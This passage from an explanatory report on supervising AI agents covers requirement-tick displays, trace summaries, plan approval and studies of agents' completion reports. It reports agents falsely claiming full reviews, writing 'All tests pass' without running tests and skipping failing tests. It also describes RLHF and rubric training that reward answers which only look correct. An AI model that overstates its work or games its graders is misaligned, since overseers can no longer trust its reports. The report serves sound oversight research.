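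The later check was much more thorough. Staff marked about a third of roughly 140 entries in the final report as needing review, many for small mistakes such as a wrong date. For about 20 entries, they could not find the work or concluded that it did not exist. They still missed some errors. Five footnotes gave the wrong number for the same ombudsman's report, and staff noticed the mistake in three but marked the other two as accurate. Their table also has no column for whether a source supported the sentence that cited it.

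The department's reviewers had therefore checked some references without establishing that all the sources existed. The emails do not show whether the number of footnotes made them more confident in the report or less inclined to check it. They may have trusted Deloitte's reputation, or assumed that checking sources was part of what the department had paid for. The proposed timetable also gave them only until the end of the next day to send comments. Rudge found the errors because he knew his colleagues' work, and did not need a better checking procedure.

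## Ticked requirements in an interface for supervising AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as opening web pages, filling in forms or running code, often while the person who set the task does something else. The purchasing manager could ask one to find both suppliers' prices online and calculate the five-year totals. The manager would get the totals and a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Traces are long and tedious to read, so designers look for ways to condense them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried several, including a list of the task's requirements with a green tick beside each one the agent had apparently met.

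### What a supervisor sees

Their three studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that can operate a web browser, run code and handle files. It first proposes a plan that the user can edit. One side of the screen then lists the plan's steps, a line of text for each action and a short summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the browser live and stores screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The agent asks for approval before doing anything it can't undo, and it finishes with a summary headed "Final Answer".

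Products in 2026 offer different sets of these features. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists plan previews, confirmation of risky steps, a way to pause or take over, and explanations of actions among the most practical. *Computer Use*, documentation from the small vendor Osaurus, describes an agent that shows its steps live in a chat window, with approval cards, and gives a single summary at the end. Microsoft's pre-release guide to its computer-using agent describes more distant supervision. The agent contacts a designated person when it needs confirmation or more information, so that person has to rely on the agent to recognise when it needs help.

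Some coding agents also keep a task list. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents had used list-keeping tools in 1,211 of 5,851 recorded sessions with developers. The agent writes and updates the list itself. It typically writes the list early, in terms close to the user's request, and makes more detailed plans after reading the code. In the 535 sessions that had both a list and plans in ordinary prose, the two agreed poorly (0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who watches the list may therefore be following a broad early outline instead of the steps the agent later chose. The agents' closing summaries were also incomplete, mentioning only about one action in eleven.

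### Errors that people missed in the full trace

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, each ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website, and ten of twelve attempts at a price comparison. For the price comparison, the agent had to work out how much a family with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits.

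In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get different prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

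Some participants noticed signs of a problem and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Others thought a slightly incomplete result was good enough. One asked for all the tuna appetisers, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and was satisfied.

These were joint failures of a person and an agent, and the study had no other display for comparison, so it can't show how many came from the design of the trace. Participants did complain, though, that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured how much of a trace helps someone check the answer. Across 96 recorded web tasks, agents took about twelve steps on average, and only about three contained anything needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly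 page loading, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification, the closest of the three to a checklist, had two parts. One listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. The other listed assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership did not want guest passes.

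Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also reply that they had too little information to judge, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. Each design came with two wrong answers and one correct one. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged rightly | Correct answers judged rightly | Average time on wrong answers |
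|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 seconds |

The checklist did best, but it beat the flowchart by only six answers out of 23, and each design had its own tasks, so the checklist's wrong answers may have been easier to spot. Participants also spent the longest on the checklist, and they went back to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Several found the checklist confusing because it didn't follow the order of events. This confusion may have helped them by sending them to look at what the agent had done.

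Other parts of the checklist were probably more useful than the ticks. Participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. Another participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other summaries gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any". As in the opening example of the 1,000 reports, an overseer can learn more from a gap than from a full set of ticks.

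When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. The flowchart emphasised the process most, so it gave participants the most support for this reasoning. But an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still misread a price. The presence of evidence reassured others. One accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of", treating a screenshot for each criterion as proof that the criterion was met.

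### Ticks, question marks and crosses

The third study compared a new interface with the plain Magentic-UI trace. The new interface kept the trace and added a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. The top of the list showed a count of each mark. The interface also listed assumptions, highlighted the relevant text and parts of screenshots, and linked each requirement to its evidence and to the original websites.

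Twelve new participants each used each display to judge four answers, of which two were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser freely. They rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7. The published averages are detailed enough to work out how many answers fell into each group.

| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
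| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All verdicts that were right | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The rise from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, came entirely from two correct answers that participants no longer rejected. Participants caught as many wrong answers with the new interface as without it, but they took 41 seconds less on average to catch one.

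The larger change was in confidence. With the plain trace, participants were much surer of the correct answers they accepted than of the wrong ones, so a manager could have asked how confident they were and rechecked the doubtful cases. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both, so their confidence no longer helped to identify mistakes.

Participants received the list already filled in, as the purchasing manager did. They accepted no more wrong answers than before but felt surer of them, whereas the Dutch auditors who completed a disclosure checklist themselves became more lenient in their judgments. The extra confidence does not change the verdict of someone who has to give one within five minutes, but it could do harm at work, where a person with doubts might ask a colleague or postpone a payment. The study did not test such decisions.

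### Where the ticks came from

The researchers prepared the marks by hand, following the agent's own account in its trace. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a green tick. Suppose someone asks for the price of a Friday train. The agent tries to select Friday, but the website stays on Thursday, and the agent records that it searched for Friday. The list would then show a green tick for "Search covers Friday" next to the Thursday price.

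The interface could therefore show a question mark or a cross only when the agent's record revealed a problem. The marks could flag a search recorded as failed, but not a mistake the agent hadn't detected. The tick repeated the agent's claim more prominently, so an overseer who had read that claim in the trace learned nothing new from the tick. How informative the marks were overall also depends on how often wrong answers had only green ticks, and the reported results don't separate those answers from the rest.

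One participant doubted the ticks because the agent appeared "100% confident" every time and had no way to express less certainty. Two suspected that the overview was incomplete when it listed few or no assumptions. But many checked the parts that were easiest to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant predicted that they would check only some of the requirements because there were so many.

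Another participant accepted an answer after considering the whole display, saying, "The requirements, they make sense to me." The planning steps and assumptions also made sense to this participant. But a requirement can make sense without the agent having met it.

### How much the ticks contributed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that false ticks may have raised participants' confidence because they formed "a highly visible set of green checkmarks". They did not test this. The interface also showed highlights, links, assumptions and a short summary, and no group saw it without the ticks, so any of these features could have made participants more confident.

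The estimates are also imprecise. Confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect, but the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. This estimate is based on only eleven answers with each display, and the calculation treats them as independent although some participants probably gave more than one. The interval for the time saved on correct rejections includes zero. The interface may still affect error detection despite the equal counts of 13, which by a rough calculation are compatible with a change of almost 30 percentage points in either direction.

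The tests may also have made the two displays look more alike than they would in everyday use, because many participants did the task themselves in the browser, and several said they would not make that effort in ordinary life. The hand-made annotations could also be better than those a real product would generate, since software would have to identify the requirements, judge whether the agent had met them and find the assumptions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for part of this work. It tests whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, and locate the evidence for them.

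An experiment without ticks produced much the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and presents them as working pages, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place and the relevant parts highlighted in red. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong city can correct the search on that page. Fourteen people recruited at a university checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat display with links to the sources for the other four. The full trace was available in both.

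| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right result when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Right result when the agent was correct | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Average time on tasks completed correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |

The differences in confidence and time were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Here too, people worked faster and felt surer without clearly catching more errors. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own investigation, but others only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

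HANSEL's results make it less likely that green ticks were the whole explanation in the Microsoft study, because well-organised evidence seems able to raise confidence by itself. False ticks could still add to the effect. The greater confidence in HANSEL's case may also have been partly justified. Accuracy rose by seven percentage points, and a larger experiment might confirm a real improvement, although probably not one big enough to match the rise in confidence.

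### Approving a plan in advance

Many agents show their plan before they start, which gives users a chance to stop a mistake before it happens. But a plan can be complete without being correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people supervise an agent based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on six simulated everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the agent's plans covered everything their tasks required but were still flawed.

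The 63 people who couldn't change anything are the most useful group for judging how well a plan predicts the result, because the agent carried out every plan exactly as they had seen it. They said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
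| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Arrange a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied from task to task, although the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan mentioned both exchanges the user wanted but put them in a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. The plan for Japan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, which even a careful reader of the plan could not have foreseen.

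The researchers counted any trust in a flawed plan as misplaced. That is harsh for the credit card task, since the agent usually paid the bill correctly despite the flaw, but fair for the currency exchange, where the participants' tutorial had explained the one-action-per-step rule.

Letting people edit the plan did not make them better at judging when to trust it. It helped a little with the currency exchange, raising success from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But participants damaged plans that were already correct, and when the agent then worked without further supervision, correct results for the alarms fell from 95% to 75%. Supervising the individual actions was more useful for the trip to Japan, raising success from 6% to 23%, because people could see the unsuitable itinerary and reject it.

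When a language model refines its plan, people may trust the plan more without good reason. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that refinement raised people's trust, although it did not make them significantly better at evaluating the plan. Explanations from the model improved people's evaluations but barely changed their trust.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies based on plans, which can make plans worthwhile. But participants using those strategies did not show an equally strong improvement in stopping such actions once they were visible. Interviews suggested that people intervened when they recognised that their judgment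 was needed, and that having a button to press was not enough.

### Watching the work in progress

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they monitored agents in real time, as well as setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing its finished work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), twelve regular users of agents described what they did during waits of up to several minutes. Ten often watched for mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but most found the trace hard to follow. A participant without a technical background could not evaluate it at all and said, "I basically trust it."

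Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that points out decisions the agent has made without instructions, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas and answers questions about the work. Sixteen people used an agent with and without the panel to make short videos or build small web applications. They spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it.

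Participants also felt more involved in what the agent was doing, with the median rating rising from 3.5 to 5 out of 7. Their ratings of how well they understood what it was doing rose only from 4.5 to 5, and their ratings for noticing choices they had not asked for rose from 5 to 6, but neither change was statistically significant. Some participants said in interviews that the panel had revealed gaps in their instructions. The experiment could not measure whether participants caught more mistakes, because the tasks had no single correct result. It does show that a display can make people feel much more involved without a comparable gain in how well they think they understand the work. The median rating for mental demand also rose with the panel, from 2.5 to 5.

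A display of the agent's reasoning can influence trust too. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed either no thinking before it replied or thoughts written to seem supportive or expert. Trust and perceived empathy differed significantly between the versions. Those conversations were very different from supervising an agent at work, but the displayed thoughts, much like the marks in the Microsoft study, were chosen by the researchers.

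*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example by hiding unfavourable terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they were less aware of it, because they concentrated on a split screen that showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. They sometimes avoided a manipulation without identifying it, so their good results are not evidence that they would have noticed the agent falling for one.

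## Completion reports written by the agent being checked

The ticks in the Microsoft study came from an agent's own account of its work. Many people get such an account directly, in a closing report with the line "All tasks done", a list of changes and perhaps a fully ticked plan. Someone who was away while the agent worked may read only this report before accepting the result.

A tool measures a coverage percentage, but an agent can write a closing report without measuring anything. If the agent skips a file without noticing, its report won't mention the gap, and if it does notice, it may still write "done". The more often it writes "done" after failing, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1, and the weaker the report is as evidence that the work succeeded.

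### How often agents claim a complete review

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five long review tasks of 100 to 519 files each, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Software searched the record of each run for at least one line from every file, and a language model classified how the final report described the review's coverage.

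| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 409 (52.8%) had a false claim of completeness. Even if every complete review also had such a claim, its likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.528, or 1.9. At most 366 of the 775 claims would then be true, so a reader should have considered any one of them slightly more likely to be false than true. Reports that disclosed no gap, with or without an explicit claim, were even weaker evidence, since at most 37% of them came from complete reviews, compared with 32% of all reports.

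The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Even a true claim of completeness therefore did not guarantee a good review, partly because a file counted as opened once the agent had read one line. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects (77%), but their readers at least knew to look further.

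Some agents read a defect and still did not report it. When researchers gave a model one faulty proof to certify, in the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly, so the error did not appear in its report. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none.

In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues compared runs where the agent had to delegate parts of the review to other agents with runs where it could not. Delegation raised the number of complete reviews from 258 to 405 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with an undisclosed gap rose from 81% to 94%, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Claims of completeness became more believable because agents finished the work more often, even though they were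 no more honest about remaining gaps.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The researchers built large, demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Agents can also report very accurately. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether they can express advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An independent grader agreed with 2,959 of the 2,969 final reports that a problem was solved or unsolved, and the other ten were all false claims of success. The reports were probably this accurate because an agent can run Lean's checks before it reports, while a file review has no equivalent. How far to trust a claim of success still depends on how many attempts succeeded, because the fewer that did, the larger the share of success claims that were false.

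### What summaries leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each agent's closing report with its stated plan and with the software's log of its actions. They found that the reports mention about one action in eleven, but most of the omission was unavoidable because the typical log had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. They also had a language model reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, and it scored about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The reports' brevity explains much of this low score too, since four claims that each matched a real action would score only about 0.13 against 59 actions.

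Less complete reports gave overseers little warning that a developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports from sessions where this happened left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than reports from other sessions.

When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log. Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average, so a reader could mistake the intended work for the actual work. But part of the link between departures and plan-like reports comes from how the researchers measured it. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. A report can therefore resemble the plan more than the log only if the agent departed from the plan, so some link is likely whatever agents write.

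The study gives no reliable rate of false statements. A language model judged 35% of the claims unsupported by the log, but it agreed with hand coding on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35% figure. When the model and the hand coding disagreed, the model usually accepted the agent's claim (37 of 44 cases). In one session from the sample, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them.

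### What summaries get wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate, using the same collection of coding sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

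Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often alongside real achievements. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user wanted to update didn't change. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had run on the previous version.

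An overseer who followed up either report would have found a real test result or health check. To catch the error, they would have had to check whether that evidence applied to the claim. Citations can have the same problem when the cited page is real and relevant but doesn't support the sentence. Such errors are difficult to catch even with the full record. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it missed about 40% of the ones annotators had marked. Errors that users never notice may be even harder to catch, and the 339 challenged claims include none of them.

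### How well users notice false reports

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures from the user's side. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and, with the help of a language model, found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
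|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Answers criticism with flattery |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips a failing test to make it "pass" |

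False accounts of the agent's own actions made up 10.3% of the failures that users complained about. This figure doesn't measure how often agents fail. It probably understates the share of false reports, because users can complain only about what they notice, and they are more likely to notice an agent running all night than a step that an agent wrongly reported as done.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures rated as more serious tended to be rated as less noticeable (rank correlation −0.61). False accounts of actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice.

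On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. But people can only report failures they noticed, so their ratings may be too optimistic. The study asked people how easy failures were to notice but did not test whether they would catch a false report. One participant now reviewed the changed code before accepting it "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

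### Figures from developers

Developers also test for false claims of completion and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed the card for the earlier Claude Fable 5, puts that model's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work.

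The large fall from 65.2% to 4.6% was on code summaries, and it may not carry over to other tasks, such as an audit of 500 documents. In the file reviews, Claude Fable 5 left a gap undisclosed or falsely claimed full coverage in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs (75%). Claude Opus 5 did so in 59% of its incomplete runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 83%. Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within either the Claude or the GPT family were more open about incomplete reviews.

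### How training can reward looking right

Training may be one cause of overstated reports, because it makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's ratings or from a second model that imitates those ratings. If raters prefer fuller answers, as users of Search Arena preferred answers with more citations, the model learns to write fuller answers whether or not they are correct.

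*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), is an early test of how this affects evaluators. They asked people to judge the work of small language models before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. For the passages, the training score imitated either judgments of similar answers or the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, it depended on the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple ones. The evaluators accepted the following shares of wrong answers:

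| Task and source of the training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. After training, some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and these programs were also harder to read. On the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less.

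When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the scores caused the problem, rather than training itself. The models are now very old and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the effect may differ in size in current systems.

### Rubrics that reward what is present

More recent training often replaces an overall rating with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share met. Training then directly increases this score, which may be little more than a completeness metric.

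Suppose the rubric for the purchasing report has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for things the report should contain and one for accurate figures. A report that covers everything but misreads the service charge scores 0.9. One that leaves out two costs its writer could not confirm, but gets the rest right, scores 0.8, so training would favour the report with the wrong total.

Real rubrics can be just as lopsided. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being verifiably correct or avoiding something undesirable. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, then had three leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions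 when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's medical answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers had grown much longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. The grader used in training was strong and mostly applied the rubric properly, so the main problem was what the rubric left out.

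A weak grader also awarded ticks that answers had not earned. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical questions, all three judges rejected 39% of the newly gained ticks early in training and 65% later. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, about a third of the undeserved ticks went to answers that met only part of a criterion, and another third went to answers where the grader had inferred content that was not stated.

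Rubric training also produced gains. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the model trained with the strong grader improved throughout training, while the one trained with the weak grader peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards responses for including something, so it may miss the same faults. The judges that preferred the original model were language models, so their preference doesn't settle the question either. The safer conclusion is that better grading helps and that a rubric still needs enough weight on errors.

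Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes tests in which a grader still awards a tick after the researchers delete the content that earned it. Cancelling an undeserved tick can change whether training encourages or discourages an answer. Its proposed method gives credit for supported content and revises the rubric as the model's errors change. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at every training step. A model may then gain less from a template that touches on every item, but omitting criteria doesn't help a grader recognise a wrong figure.

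### From fuller answers to false reports

The experiments on RLHF and rubrics trained models to answer questions or write short programs, so they do not establish that training causes false reports on long tasks. Smyth and colleagues think this is plausible because a grader that sees only the final report may give a lower score to an agent that admits a gap than to one that claims full coverage. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates how software responds to an agent. It learned to add assurances of success to its simulated responses, which raised its scores from a judge without making the responses more accurate.

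False reports could also arise without any grader being fooled. If the training tasks are so easy that a model always finishes them, "done" is always true, and the model never learns when to write anything else. It might then keep writing "done" on tasks that are too long or tedious for it to finish. If this is the cause, training needs to include some tasks the model cannot complete, whereas if graders are being fooled, they need to examine the record of the work.

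OpenAI tried the latter with o3, training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported that this reduced the false claims. Its later GPT-5.6 models still left gaps undisclosed or claimed full coverage in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. This result cannot show whether the training helped, because there was no version of the same models without such training for comparison. The file reviews could also be finished, so an agent that had learned to admit failure on impossible tasks might not have recognised that it had anything to admit.

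## Displays and procedures that test for correctness

An organisation can decide what its overseers see, and when, even if it can't count on agents to report gaps in their own work. Before adding a metric to the overseers' dashboard, it should test whether the metric differs between correct and incorrect work, and whether overseers who see it reject more of the incorrect work. Both tests are needed because overseers may ignore an informative metric or give too much weight to a weak one.

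### Auditing the metric

Suppose a company draws a random sample of 400 past outputs and has specialists who cannot see the dashboard check each one against an independent standard. They find 280 correct and 120 incorrect. The company then looks up what the dashboard showed for each output.

| Display | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 266 | 96 |
| At least one gap | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 280 | 120 |

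The full display appeared on 266 of the 280 correct outputs (95%) and on 96 of the 120 incorrect ones (80%), so its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. A full display therefore raises the probability of correctness only from 70% to 73.5%, as in the opening example, which assumed the same rates.

With a sample of 400, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.08 to 1.30, and even a ratio of 1.30 would raise the probability of correctness only to 75%. The ratio for a gap is 0.25, with an interval from about 0.13 to 0.47, so an output with a gap has between a 24% and a 52% chance of being correct. This company would do better to show its overseers the gaps than the overall score.

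### Testing the people who see it

The company could test how the display affects overseers by giving reviewers the same outputs and showing or hiding the display at random. Psychologists analyse such experiments with signal detection theory. Here the hit rate is the share of incorrect outputs that reviewers reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the same terms to airport screeners, who decide whether to stop or clear bags that may contain a prohibited item.

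A reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. If reviewers reject correct and incorrect work equally often, d′ is 0. The formula assumes that reviewers' suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of work.

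Here are invented results for three displays, with 400 outputs reviewed under each condition.

| Display | Incorrect outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 120 (50%) | 28 of 280 (10%) | 1.28 |
| A | 72 of 120 (60%) | 42 of 280 (15%) | 1.29 |
| B | 48 of 120 (40%) | 18 of 280 (6%) | 1.27 |
| C | 84 of 120 (70%) | 28 of 280 (10%) | 1.81 |

With display A, reviewers catch 12 more incorrect outputs but also reject 14 more correct ones. They become stricter without getting better at telling the two apart. Display A could still be worthwhile if a wrong output would do serious harm, but asking reviewers to be stricter might achieve the same. Display B makes them more lenient, and only display C improves their judgment.

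Reviewers would probably work fastest and feel most confident with display B, because it would give them fewer doubts to investigate. Speed and confidence are therefore poor evidence that a display works. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested requirement ticks, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Undetected mutants in code review

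Google's code review tool can show the author and reviewers of a change the mutants that the tests did not detect, which is more specific than a coverage percentage. The tool makes these mutants only in new or edited lines that the tests have run. For the delivery function described earlier, reviewers might see the mutant with "at least 50" and ask which version the shop wanted.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, compared 662,584 code changes in projects that used these mutants with about 8.8 million changes in projects that used only coverage. During review, programmers edited a median of one block of test code when shown mutants and none when shown only coverage. The typical change had one undetected mutant on display when its review began and none when it ended. The more often mutants had been shown in a file before, the fewer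 new ones its tests missed (rank correlation −0.50), so programmers seem to have learned to write stronger tests.

The researchers also examined 1,502 serious bugs that Google had already fixed. For 1,043 of them (70%), the old tests missed at least one mutant of the faulty code that the tests added with the fix detected. The old tests had already run the code that introduced these bugs, so measuring coverage could not have revealed the gap in testing. The other 30% had no such mutant. The researchers sampled 50 of these and found 23 that no obvious kind of mutation could represent, such as subtle configuration changes. They concluded that mutants can help show whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right algorithm.

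Projects chose whether to use mutants, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although the researchers ruled out some explanations, such as larger code changes. The 70% is also an optimistic estimate of how many bugs mutants would prevent, because a programmer would have had to see the right mutant and write a good test in response. The study can't provide a hit rate because it measured the tests programmers wrote, not how many faulty changes reviewers approved.

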